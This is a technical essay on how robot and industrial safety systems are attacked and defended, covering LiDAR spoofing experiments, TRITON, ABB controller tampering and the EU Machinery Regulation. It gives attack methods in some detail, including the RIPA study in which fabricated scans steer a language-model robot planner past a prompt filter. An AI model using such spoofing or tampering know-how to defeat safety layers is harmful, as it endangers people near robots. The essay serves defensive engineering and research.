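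A simple model gives the conditions for an outbreak. Let c be the number of robots that come within range of an infected one, f the fraction of them that are still vulnerable, and q the chance that an attack succeeds. Each infected robot then infects on average

R = c · f · q

others. With c = 6, f = 1 and q = 0.5, R is 3, and the infection grows from one robot to 3 new ones, then 9, then 27. If the owner updates 80% of the fleet, f falls to 0.2 and R to 0.6. An outbreak then reaches only 2.5 robots on average, including the first. Updating most of a fleet can therefore stop a worm from spreading widely, although each robot without the update remains open to a direct attack.

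Safety plans for a fleet often assume that robots fail independently. Suppose a site has ten robots, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, two or more robots will fail on the same day about once in 22,000 days. The site might therefore reasonably employ one supervisor who can deal with one runaway robot at a time. But a worm can infect all ten robots, wait, and start dangerous movements in all of them at the same moment.

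Neither spare robots of the same type nor robots that monitor each other solve this, because the worm can disable the monitors too. Buying different models from one maker may not help much either. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) explains that the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 share common firmware, which is why UniPwn affected both four-legged robots and humanoids. The official records for UniBLEed list only the G1 EDU, and The Hacker News describes its effect on other models as unconfirmed.

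Robots can also share a weakness without being near each other. Qu and colleagues used a flaw in Unitree's cloud management to take over any G1 connected to the internet. But a company can also fix its cloud service for every customer at once. Unitree's ownership check blocked the exact sequence Laflamme had used to spread from one G1 to the other, and owners didn't have to install anything.

An update may not fix a robot that is already infected. Makris warns that an intruder could hide a program in the robot's startup routine and block new firmware without the owner noticing. The owner would then have to reinstall the software from a trusted source outside the robot, and keep the robot away from infected ones until that was done. Mayoral-Vilches says that owners need to hack the robot to really secure it, but advises them to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth as a short-term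 precaution.

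## LiDAR spoofing: correct limits applied to false sensor data

An attacker can defeat a motion-safety layer without access to the robot's computer, because the layer depends on sensors, and some sensors accept signals that anyone nearby can send. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in LiDAR, which many mobile robots and self-driving cars use to detect obstacles. Isolated networks and verified updates do not prevent LiDAR spoofing, because the false data reach the sensor as light.

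### How false returns add and hide obstacles

A LiDAR fires short laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections. The light travels to the obstacle and back, so the distance is

d = c·t/2

where t is the time and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 m per nanosecond. A reflection after 8 nanoseconds puts an obstacle 1.2 m away, and one after 4 nanoseconds puts it 0.6 m away. The measurements together form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of points. As *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, an attacker's light reaches the sensor the same way as the reflections do, so the sensor accepts it as real.

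*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for LiDAR spoofing attacks, covers two main kinds. Point injection adds a fake obstacle, using pulses timed to look like reflections from a wall or a car. Point removal hides a real obstacle, either by shifting its points to where the software ignores them or by flooding the sensor with pulses that drown out the real reflections. Standard cybersecurity defences have difficulty detecting either kind, because the attacker manipulates the measurement itself. An authentication tag on a LiDAR message would correctly show that the LiDAR sent it, but the distances in the message would still be wrong.

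Two features found in newer LiDARs make spoofing harder. Some LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses, so an attacker cannot predict the scan. Others use pulse fingerprinting, which apparently varies the interval between paired pulses and rejects returns with the wrong interval. Manufacturers introduced both features to keep nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, not for security.

### Spoofing a car at 60 km/h

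Earlier experiments attacked LiDARs that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h, from at most 15 m away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested spoofing attacks on a car moving at up to 60 km/h, from up to 110 m away (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, NDSS 2025).

The researchers' roadside device used an infrared camera to find the LiDAR and a motor to keep two lasers pointed at it. At 100 m, a one-degree aiming error puts a beam about 1.7 m off target. The device's parts cost about $2,300. The laboratory instruments and laptop that ran it cost another $11,400, mostly for one signal generator, for which the researchers name much cheaper substitutes.

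On a closed private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof past a pedestrian who stood 2 m to the side of the lane. The researchers tested two LiDARs, each with its own detection software. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with and without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128 with fingerprinting, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack |
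|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake, not counting reaction time. With the Horizon, the attack therefore hid the pedestrian almost completely until it was too late to stop. Speed made no clear difference to the success rate.

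The results for the AT128 are weaker. Sato and colleagues used a more advanced attack against its fingerprinting, which was effective at distances beyond 40 m. At 20 to 30 m, however, the software missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. The researchers attribute the drop in success to their device, which often failed to detect the LiDAR's own pulses, and expect better equipment to fix it.

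In these tests, the detection software did not control the car. To test the effect on driving, the researchers also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that had an older LiDAR and ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car. When the attack hid the mock car, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 km/h. In a second test, at 15 km/h, a false wall stopped the vehicle for as long as the attack lasted. The paper gives no success rates for these two demonstrations.

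A speed of 5 km/h is 1.4 m/s, close to that of the mobile robot in the earlier stopping-distance example, so the crash is more direct evidence about slow robots than about cars in traffic. Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi, which may have its own defences, and their device needs a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving targets because it requires precise aiming and continuous contact. The paper studies malware inside the LiDAR, which would avoid this problem.

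### Robots, mirrors and radio waves

A motion-safety layer may also use LiDAR to work out where the robot is, for example to keep it out of a forbidden area. Many robots do this with SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map while finding the robot's position on it. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) used a laser to attack a rig with a LiDAR and a motion sensor, like those on mobile robots. The attack caused severe position errors in nearly 100% of trials with each of three SLAM programs.

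Some attacks need no laser. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used a flat mirror that a motor turned back and forth, and caused position errors of up to 6.03 m with the AT128 LiDAR. The AT128's interference protection did not prevent this, presumably because the misleading light came from the LiDAR's own pulses. With an error that large, a robot could drive through a forbidden area while its motion-safety layer calculated that it was outside.

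*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used fixed mirrors to add false obstacles and to hide real ones from Autoware. A shop window or a polished lift door might do the same by accident. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2025), Jin, Jiang and colleagues manipulated LiDAR output with electromagnetic interference. A defence that checks only for hostile laser pulses would miss this attack.

### A correct rule and a false gap

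A small error in distance is enough to make the layer's rule fail. Suppose a robot's layer allows 0.1 s for its reaction and assumes braking at 3 m/s². The LiDAR reports a gap of 1.2 m. By the stopping-distance formula, the layer can permit a speed of 2.4 m/s:

2.4 × 0.1 + 2.4² / (2 × 3) = 0.24 + 0.96 = 1.2 m

The true gap is 0.6 m. Even if the layer orders braking at once, the robot covers 0.24 m before the brakes act, which leaves 0.36 m. Its speed on impact is

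√(2.4² − 2 × 3 × 0.36) = √3.6 ≈ 1.9 m/s

A LiDAR timing error of just 4 nanoseconds gave the layer a false gap. The layer applied its rule correctly to that gap, so its log would contain no violation. With the true gap, it would have allowed only about 1.6 m/s.

If the attacker hides the obstacle completely, the layer does not brake, and the robot hits it at full speed. Two rules can make this attack harder. The first is to brake for any return within the robot's stopping distance. An object detector can ignore a flood of random points because they aren't shaped like a person or a car, but a layer with this simpler rule would probably stop, because some of the points would appear close to the robot. The second rule, for indoor use, is to treat missing returns as a fault instead of free space, since nearly every beam should hit a wall. Both rules would cause extra stops, the first in dust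 or rain and the second near black or shiny surfaces that return little light.

### Margins for measurement error

Control engineers have a method for ordinary sensor errors. The control barrier inequality in the first section checks each command u against the true state x, but the layer has only an estimate x̂. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let L₁ be the most that L_f h + α(h) can change per unit of error in the state, and let L₂ be the same for L_g h. Using x̂ in place of x can then change the result by at most L₁ε + L₂ε‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. A measurement-robust control barrier function subtracts this amount in advance:

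L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − (L₁ε + L₂ε‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

If a command satisfies this stricter condition, it also satisfies the original one for every true state that the measurement allows. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced the method. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues combined it with a backup manoeuvre and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. The combined method was more robust to measurement errors than standard barrier functions.

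For the robot in the example, the method amounts to subtracting ε from the reported gap. If the LiDAR can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, the layer treats a reported 1.2 m as 1.1 m and allows 2.29 m/s instead of 2.4 m/s. At this slightly lower speed, the guarantee holds for any error up to 0.1 m.

The guarantee holds only for errors within that bound. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* describes the method as safe "under a known bound on state uncertainty". An engineer typically finds the bound by comparing the sensor's readings with known distances, in tests that don't include attacks. If an attacker adds 0.6 m to the gap in the example, the robot with the 0.1 m margin still hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) adds machine learning to the method, but errors learned from normal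 operation would not include a deliberate attack either.

The designer also cannot simply choose an error bound large enough to cover attacks. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away to a commercial stereo camera, and a robot with a 20 m margin could not move inside most buildings.

A different approach is to find and discard the false data. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems*, calculate what the LiDAR should measure at each of several estimated positions. They reject estimates that do not fit the scan and remove sectors of the scan that appear compromised. The controller uses what remains, and the paper proves that the resulting commands are safe if enough genuine data is left. In a test with a delivery drone in a city, the method kept the drone safe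 where a baseline failed. Calculating the expected measurements seems to require knowing the surroundings in advance, so the method would work better for fixed walls than for a person who has just entered.

### Redundant sensors and false stops

A robot with several sensors can keep working safely when an attacker deceives one of them, but whether it does depends on how the safety layer combines their readings. Suppose a robot has a LiDAR, a camera and an ultrasonic sensor, and each independently misses a person 1% of the time and reports a nonexistent obstacle 0.1% of the time.

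| Rule for stopping | Person missed, no attack | Person missed, one sensor blinded | False stop, no attack | False stop, one sensor shown a false obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Any of three reports one | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 100% |
| At least two of three report one | 0.03% | 2% | 0.0003% | 0.2% |

Stopping whenever any one sensor detects a person protects people best, but it triples the false stops and lets an attacker halt the robot by spoofing one sensor. Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates false stops, but an attacker who blinds one sensor raises the risk of missing a person to 2%, higher than the risk with a single working sensor and no attack. Stopping for any detection is usually better for a robot that can safely stand still, while requiring agreement is easier to justify for a fast vehicle with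 traffic behind it.

The percentages hold only if the sensors fail independently. Adding a second LiDAR helps little, because an attacker can aim a second device at it. Sato and colleagues add that LiDARs on the same car rarely scan the same area, so the attacker may not need a second device. Sensors of different types are harder to deceive together, but glass makes them disagree even without an attack, because a laser passes through a clean pane that an ultrasonic sensor detects. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of combining sensor types among the field's overlooked problems.

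Stereo cameras, which estimate distance by matching the same spot in two images, can also be fooled. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to produce false matches, without machine learning. They tested the attack on two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435, and on a system that combines stereo images with LiDAR. In a real driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving system. The defences they tested did not work, so they propose their own, which detects and suppresses doubtful matches.

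A layer can also monitor the LiDAR for attacks. Sato and colleagues expect flooding to be easy to detect from its random pattern, and recommend that the vehicle then slow down or use another fail-safe. Detecting the attack does not recover the scene, though. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) points out that a flooded point cloud is nearly random noise with no structure left to work from, and therefore reconstructs the scene from the raw light signal instead. Without such a method or another sensor, the layer has to slow or stop the robot, so the attack still interrupts the robot's work even though it causes no collision.

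### Old readings and safety scanners

A correct reading becomes false if it is too old. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a person who walks towards it at 1 m/s. A reading that was right 0.3 s ago now overstates the gap by 0.6 m, the same error as in the spoofing example. The layer should therefore subtract the distance that both could have covered since the measurement:

usable gap = reported gap − (v_robot + v_person) × age

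This matters especially when the layer uses a vision-language model to decide whether something in the camera's view is a person. The model takes a fraction of a second or more to produce each result, and the person may have moved by then. Designers can have the robot keep farther from a possible person as the latest result ages, and let it come closer when a new one arrives. If the result passes a certain age, the robot should stop.

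A freshness limit reduces working time whenever a camera drops frames or a network is busy. It protects against lost messages and, if the sensor itself sets an authenticated timestamp, against an attacker who replays an old recording. It does not protect against a laser aimed at the LiDAR, because the false reading is fresh.

Factories often use certified safety scanners, which are LiDARs built for protecting people. Such a scanner tests itself continuously, responds within a known time and switches off its output if it detects an internal fault. This makes it a much better basis for a motion-safety layer than an ordinary LiDAR. But certification mainly covers faults and foreseeable disturbances such as dirt or stray light, so it is not evidence that the scanner resists an attacker who studies its pulses and sends matching ones.

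Safety scanners stop the robot for anything that enters the protected area, whether a leg or a plastic bag. Many scan only one plane near the floor, so they can miss a tabletop or an outstretched arm. A camera that recognises people could reduce needless stops, but if it can overrule the scanner, an attacker needs to deceive only the camera. It is safer to let the camera slow the robot further but never cancel a stop.

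### Deceiving the planner or the layer

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested what happens when a language model that plans a robot's movements receives false distances. In a TurtleBot3 simulation, a program divided each LiDAR scan into eight directions and described in words which were clear and which had a close obstacle. The description became part of the model's standing instructions. The attacker published fabricated scans on the robot's ROS 2 network, without using a laser.

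The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, drove forward when all directions were clear. When the false scan showed an obstacle only in front, it turned left. When the scan showed obstacles all around, or everywhere except in front, it stopped. Each of the three false scans had the intended effect in 30 of 30 runs.

In the first two cases, the model responded sensibly to the data it received. Stopping with a clear path ahead was a poorer decision, which Dorzhiev attributes to a rule about being boxed in. The perfect success rate mainly shows that nothing in the system compared the scan with another sensor or with earlier scans. Dorzhiev's filter against hostile instructions let 58 of 570 disguised text attacks through and did not inspect the sensor description.

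An attacker who can publish false scans on an unprotected ROS 2 network can also publish speed commands and drive the robot directly. Dorzhiev acknowledges this, but argues that false scans are harder to detect. The planner then issues the harmful command, the log contains an obstacle that appears to justify it, and a monitor that accepts any command from the planner will let it through. Authenticated messaging would block both attacks, but it would not stop an attacker from using a laser to create false readings in the sensor.

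A motion-safety layer with its own sensor can protect against some LiDAR spoofing. If false scans hide a shelf from the planner and the robot drives towards it, the layer still detects the shelf and brakes. But if false scans show obstacles everywhere, the planner stops the robot, and the layer cannot make it continue.

If the false data reach only the layer, the planner may still steer around the shelf, but the layer no longer protects against the planner's mistakes. If both rely on the same LiDAR, one attack can make the planner drive at the shelf and the layer allow it. This weakness is easy to create by accident in ROS 2, because any number of programs can read the same scan. A designer should trace the layer's data back to the physical sensor, not just check that the layer runs on a separate computer.

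### The Cruise collision

A false state estimate can cause serious harm without an attacker. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m, at up to roughly 3 m/s. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's November 2023 recall notice for 950 cars, the software misread the impact as a collision from the side. Pulling over is usually sensible after such a collision because it gets the car out of traffic, but with a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still.

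An ordinary motion-safety layer would probably have allowed the manoeuvre, because the speed was low and the path ahead may well have been clear. A person beneath a car is largely out of view of the sensors on its roof and sides, so a layer that uses those sensors would have had the same incomplete information as the planner.

A better rule would keep a car stopped after any impact with a possible person until an independent check shows that nobody is underneath. Cruise's recall changed the software so that a car would stay still in a case like this one. The rule would also cause false stops. If the software wrongly registered such an impact once in every 1,000 hours of driving, 950 cars driving ten hours a day would make nine or ten false stops a day, some of them in front of ambulances. Remote staff could release most of these cars after checking the camera images, but only if the cameras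 show the space under the car.

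## TRITON and industrial robots: tampering with the safety system itself

A safety layer with accurate sensors and its own computer can still fail if somebody alters the layer itself. In 2017, intruders reprogrammed the controllers that were supposed to shut down a Saudi oil refinery in an emergency. Investigators call the intruders' malware TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan.

The refinery, Petro Rabigh, is part of a large petrochemical complex on the Red Sea coast. One set of computers runs the process, and a separate safety instrumented system shuts equipment down when it detects dangerous conditions. The safety system used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. A 2019 E&E News account of the incident compares them to a home circuit breaker because they act without waiting for a person. They have the same role in a plant as a motion-safety layer has in a robot.

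### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

The intruders entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a poorly configured firewall, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022). In late May they reached an engineering workstation, a computer engineers use to program the plant's controllers. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual and blamed a mechanical failure. The refinery restarted after a week, and the intruders had two more months to work undisturbed.

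On the evening of 4 August, six controllers started a safety shutdown. The refinery stayed shut for another ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but nothing was damaged. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the security company Mandiant investigated and found that a check had failed in which the controllers' redundant processors compare their program code. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware.

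The safety system therefore worked only because the intruders had made a mistake. A version without the bugs might have stayed in the controllers unnoticed. In December 2017, ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team, warned in *HatMan* (2017) that it had no reason to think the malware's creators had left the bugs in place.

US prosecutors have charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute over the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the conspirators wanted the refinery's systems to operate unsafely while appearing normal. This is only an allegation, but the malware's design fits that aim.

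As ICS-CERT points out, disabling a safety system does no damage unless the process also fails. According to E&E News, investigators concluded that the intruders had also breached the refinery's control system, so they might have been able to cause both failures together. The lead investigator, Julian Gutmanis, described the worst case as a release of toxic gas or an explosion.

Schneider's engineers had examined the June shutdown as a random fault. Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 observable signs of the intrusion before the August shutdown, and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. An unexplained safety stop in a robot may also be a sign of tampering, so before restarting it, a technician should compare the safety layer's software and limits with a trusted copy stored elsewhere.

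### The key, the network and the workstation

Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch. Engineers can reprogram the controller when the switch is set to "program", but not when it is set to "run" or "remote". The intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in "program". In a bulletin quoted in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric Offers Additional Details on Triton Malware*, Schneider concludes that the attack would have failed with the key in the correct position.

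In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Schneider's Andrew Kling lists three "missteps" by the customer. The safety system was connected to the company's wider network, the intruders could break into the workstation, and the key was in the wrong position. Avoiding any one of these missteps might have stopped the attack.

This explanation serves Schneider's interests, and it is incomplete. According to E&E News, the malware also used a previously unknown flaw in the controller, and Schneider's specialists missed the intrusion in June. The controller was also an old design. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* dates the model to 2001 and its installation to 2007. Schneider fixed the flaw in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

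A key switch is good protection because an intruder on the network cannot turn it. But when a plant changes often, engineers need to reprogram its safety system often, so they may leave the key in "program" for convenience. Turning the key back also does not remove malware that is already in the controller. The FBI recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in "program", along with regular checks of who holds the keys.

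The FBI recommends a one-way network gateway, which lets data leave the safety system but lets nothing in. Engineers can still read the controllers' measurements from their offices, but they have to make changes from a workstation connected only to the safety network.

Later Triconex controllers accept only digitally signed programs, but ICS-CERT calls this a stop-gap at best, because an intruder on the workstation could use a signing certificate kept there to sign a malicious program. An engineer could keep the signing key on a separate device and connect it only to approve a change, but would still need a trustworthy way to see what they were approving.

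A robot's equivalent of the engineering workstation is the laptop a technician uses to set its speed limits and calibration. If that laptop also handles email, an intruder may reach the safety layer through it even when the robot is on an isolated network. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) advises plants to keep vendors' devices, and any device that also connects to other networks, off the control network. A robot's owner could keep one laptop only for this job and store it in a locked cupboard.

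### Altering an industrial robot's controller

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, also published in 2017, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, examined what an intruder could do to a factory robot. The team used an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed arm that can carry 6 kg and works inside a cage. Its controller contains a main computer that plans movements, a second that drives the motors, and a safety board built mostly from relays and simple circuits. A technician programs the arm with a teach pendant, a handheld unit with a screen and joystick.

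The researchers found flaws that gave them full control of the main computer over a network. They then changed the robot's calibration, the information on the pendant's screen and a setting that controls how a joint moves. ABB has since fixed or mitigated the flaws.

#### Control settings

A feedback controller compares each joint's measured angle with the planned one and corrects the difference. One part of the correction is proportional to the error:

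correction = K · (planned angle − measured angle)

The researchers halved the gain K for the first joint, so this part of the controller pushed half as hard for the same error. When they told the arm to move in a straight line, its tip strayed less than 2 mm from its normal path.

A motion-safety layer would probably not detect this. The commands stay within their limits, and a layer that stopped the arm for every 2 mm error would stop it too often. The error would pose little danger to a person nearby, but Quarta and colleagues point out that it can ruin a workpiece. A slightly misplaced weld in a car body could lead to an injury after the car has left the factory.

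Larger changes can make a joint overshoot or become unstable. The researchers did not test this because it might have broken the robot. A layer with its own position sensor would detect a joint moving past its limit, but the joint would travel further while braking. The layer therefore needs a margin for the worst overshoot as well as the normal stopping distance.

#### The operator's screen

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the pendant's software. The screen then showed the robot in manual mode with its motors off, although it was in automatic mode with its motors on. The pendant accepted the altered software because it did not check for a signature.

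A motion-safety layer would not react, since the robot's state and movement are normal for automatic mode. Suppose the layer allows 2 m/s in automatic mode, because nobody should be in the cage, and 0.25 m/s in manual mode. A technician who trusts the screen may step into the cage while the 2 m/s limit still applies. If the robot starts its program, the arm can move a metre in half a second.

A switch on the cage door, wired directly to the safety circuit, would cut power to the motors when the technician opened the door. A wired lamp that lights whenever the motors have power would also expose the false display. Quarta and colleagues recommend requiring the operator to confirm critical changes with a hard-wired switch. Such confirmation matters more for robots without cages. The researchers concluded from the software of ABB's two-armed YuMi that a program could switch the robot between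 manual and automatic mode, but they did not have a YuMi on which to test this.

#### Calibration

A joint's position sensor, or encoder, does not directly give the joint's true angle. The controller adds a stored correction:

estimated angle = encoder reading + calibration offset

If someone changes the offset by 5°, every estimate is wrong by 5°. The tip of a straight one-metre arm is then almost 9 cm from where the controller calculates. If the layer uses the same calibration to keep the tip at least 5 cm from a person's workplace, the tip can reach nearly 4 cm into that workplace without the layer detecting a violation.

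The layer's speed limit would still work, because a constant offset doesn't change how fast the estimated angle moves. The position limit fails because the tampering has shifted the reference the layer uses to check position.

If an intruder changes the calibration while the arm is moving, the estimated position jumps, and a controller that supervises speed and position can detect the jump and stop the arm. An intruder can avoid this by making the change while the arm is still, and the arm may then move unexpectedly when it next starts. Quarta and colleagues prepared such a change but did not run it. Instead, they showed the altered files to a technician who normally operated the robot, who judged that the effects would be destructive.

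The researchers also found that an intruder could bypass the robot's own checks on speed and position, because they ran on the computer the intruder had taken over. The safety board was better protected, since users cannot reprogram it and the emergency stop is wired to it. A separate safety layer should likewise store its own calibration and limits, and accept changes only after someone at the robot has confirmed them.

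### Tampering by hand

Many threat models exclude the most capable attackers. Nagaraja and colleagues, for example, exclude both nation-states and physical destruction. That is reasonable for a warehouse robot, but a technician who can reach the hardware directly doesn't need a state's resources to tamper with it. The lock on the ABB controller's cabinet was meant to prevent accidental electric shocks, and it was easy to get past.

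People also tamper with safety equipment because it slows them down. In a survey by Quarta and colleagues, 60% of the 20 robot specialists who replied had customised their robots' safety measures, and about 30% found the standard ones too limiting for some uses. The sample is too small to represent the industry, and customising a safety measure is not the same as disabling it. Still, the survey suggests that many people besides the manufacturer change these systems.

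The table links four kinds of physical tampering to the conditions in the first section.

| Tampering | Condition that fails | Protection | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced firmware | The layer's code and limits are unaltered | Signed firmware, secure boot, seals | Changes made after startup |
| Swapped encoder | The state estimate is within a known error | A second, independent encoder | Matching changes to both encoders |
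| Bridged emergency-stop wiring | A safe fallback exists | Two channels, regular tests of the button | Bridges in both channels, until the next test |
| Worn or disabled brakes | The actuators and brakes obey | Periodic brake tests | Damage after the latest test |

#### Firmware

With signed firmware, the controller rejects any version without a valid signature from the manufacturer. Secure boot performs this check every time the controller starts, beginning with a small program that nobody can change. Secure boot would not necessarily have stopped TRITON, which altered the copy of the firmware in the controllers' memory while they were running. The controller also has to check that copy during operation, or prevent programs from changing it.

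The stored limits and calibration need signatures as well. Quarta and colleagues suggest that each customer should be able to sign programs only for its own robots. To keep programming convenient, the robot could run unsigned programs in manual mode and require a signature before it switches to automatic mode.

Signatures don't help if someone replaces the circuit board with one that doesn't check them. A seal on the cabinet can show that somebody has opened it, if someone inspects the seal and knows its serial number. The rest of the robot can also keep the motors unpowered unless the safety board proves that it holds a secret key.

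#### Encoders

Many robot joints have a gearbox between the motor and the arm. If one encoder measures the motor and another measures the joint, the layer can compare their readings. With a 100:1 gearbox, for example, the joint should turn 30° when the motor turns 3,000°. If the joint's encoder shows 27°, the layer should stop the arm, because either somebody has swapped an encoder for one with a different scale or the gearbox has slipped.

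The comparison works only if the two encoders do not share a calibration file. After each repair, a technician can also move the joint slowly to a fixed mark on the robot's frame. If the mark is at 90° and the layer calculates 85°, the technician knows that something is wrong even if both encoders agree.

#### Emergency-stop wiring

Pressing an emergency-stop button usually opens a closed circuit. The safety relay cuts power to the motors when the current stops, so a broken wire also stops the robot. A bridge, which is a wire that bypasses the button, keeps the current flowing when someone presses the button, so the relay does not cut power.

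Most safety circuits use two channels. Pressing the emergency-stop button should open both, and if only one opens, the relay still stops the robot and prevents it from restarting. This reveals a bridge across a single channel the first time anyone presses the button. If someone has bridged both channels, pressing the button gives the relay the same signals as when nobody is pressing it. Many safety controllers send short test pulses through the wires, which can detect a short circuit between the two channels. But the pulses pass normally through a bridge across the button's own contacts, so somebody has to press the button regularly and check that the motors lose power.

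#### Brakes

To test an arm's brake, the controller closes it and makes the motor push against it. If the heaviest permitted load needs 20 newton-metres of holding torque, the test might use 30. The brake fails the test if the joint moves by more than a small set angle. A mobile robot can measure its deceleration every time it stops. If the layer is configured for 3 m/s² and the robot achieves only 2.5 m/s², the layer should lower the speed limit until someone repairs the brakes.

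An intruder could also wear out a robot's brakes and motor remotely by repeatedly starting and stopping the motor abruptly. Quarta and colleagues describe this attack but did not carry it out. Every command could be within the layer's limits. Counting hard stops would reveal the pattern and also show the owner when a heavily used robot needs an early brake test.

### Why two channels may not be enough

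Engineers add a second channel because two parts are unlikely to fail at the same time by chance. If each has a dangerous fault with probability p = 1 in 10,000, the probability that both do is p², or 1 in 100 million, by the same multiplication as in the first section.

Engineers already correct this figure for shared causes, such as heat or a design error that affects both channels. If a fraction β of the faults affects both, the probability is roughly

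P ≈ p² + β·p

With β = 2%, P is about two in a million, roughly 200 times higher than before. The standard way to lower it is to separate the channels physically and protect them from heat, moisture and electrical interference.

A deliberate attacker adds a third term:

P ≈ p² + β·p + a

Here a is the probability that somebody alters both channels on purpose. If a is one in 1,000, it outweighs the other two terms, and P is about 500 times the figure for accidental faults. Better parts do not reduce a, and neither does a third identical channel if the attacker can change all three from the same workstation. Records of past equipment failures are of little help in estimating a.

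Comparing redundant channels shows only whether they agree, not whether they are correct. At Petro Rabigh, bugs in the malware made the redundant processors fail their check. If the intruders had altered every processor in the same way, the processors would presumably have agreed. Voting among three channels is similarly weak, because two altered channels can outvote the healthy one. The system may then report the healthy channel as faulty, and a technician may replace it.

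Two channels resist an attacker better if changing each one requires a different kind of access. A designer might let technicians set one speed limit from a laptop and the other with switches inside a sealed cabinet. An intruder who controlled the laptop could then raise only the first limit. However, different channels are harder to compare than identical ones because they may measure speed in slightly different ways. The designer has to tolerate small disagreements or accept more false stops.

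Hardware can enforce some limits without a program. A steel stop can keep a joint from turning past a certain angle, and a designer can choose a motor and gearing that cannot drive the robot faster than 1 m/s on a level floor. An intruder on the network cannot remove or replace these parts, although someone with tools can. The robot's owner also has to change the hardware to raise a limit, even for a job in an empty building.

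Engineers also schedule tests on the assumption that faults are random. If a brake fails once in ten years on average and a technician tests it every week, the robot runs with a failed brake for about three and a half days before the next test, or roughly 0.1% of its working life. Someone who disables the brake just after a test has the full seven days before the next one. Unannounced, irregular tests make the attack harder to time, and a test at every startup shortens the period to a single shift.

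## The EU Machinery Regulation: which attacks the law expects a machine to withstand

No manufacturer can prepare a robot for every attack in the preceding sections, and in Europe the law will soon help decide which ones the robot must withstand. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive whose rules on control systems mentioned external influences but not malicious ones.

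Like a threat model, the Regulation states what needs protection, mainly people's health and safety, and which faults and attackers a manufacturer must consider. It does not apply to most road vehicles, machines designed specially for military or police use, or research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes many household appliances, probably including robot vacuums, but it is less clear whether a humanoid sold for housework counts as one.

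### Corruption and control systems

Annex III lists the essential safety requirements, and two of its sections deal with attacks. Section 1.1.9 covers corruption, which roughly means an unwanted change to hardware, software or data. Suppose a warehouse robot has a motion-safety layer with a stored speed limit of 1.0 m/s. The manufacturer must:

- ensure that connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not create a hazardous situation
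- identify the software and data on which the robot's compliance depends, here the layer's code and the stored limit, and protect them adequately
- protect the hardware that gives access to that software, such as a service port
- make the robot able to show at any time which safety software it is running
- make the robot collect evidence of any intervention in its software, its configuration or that hardware, whether legitimate or not.

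The protection must cover "accidental or intentional corruption", so the same rule applies whether a technician types 10 instead of 1.0 by mistake or an intruder does it on purpose. However, the protection only has to be adequate, a term the Regulation does not define.

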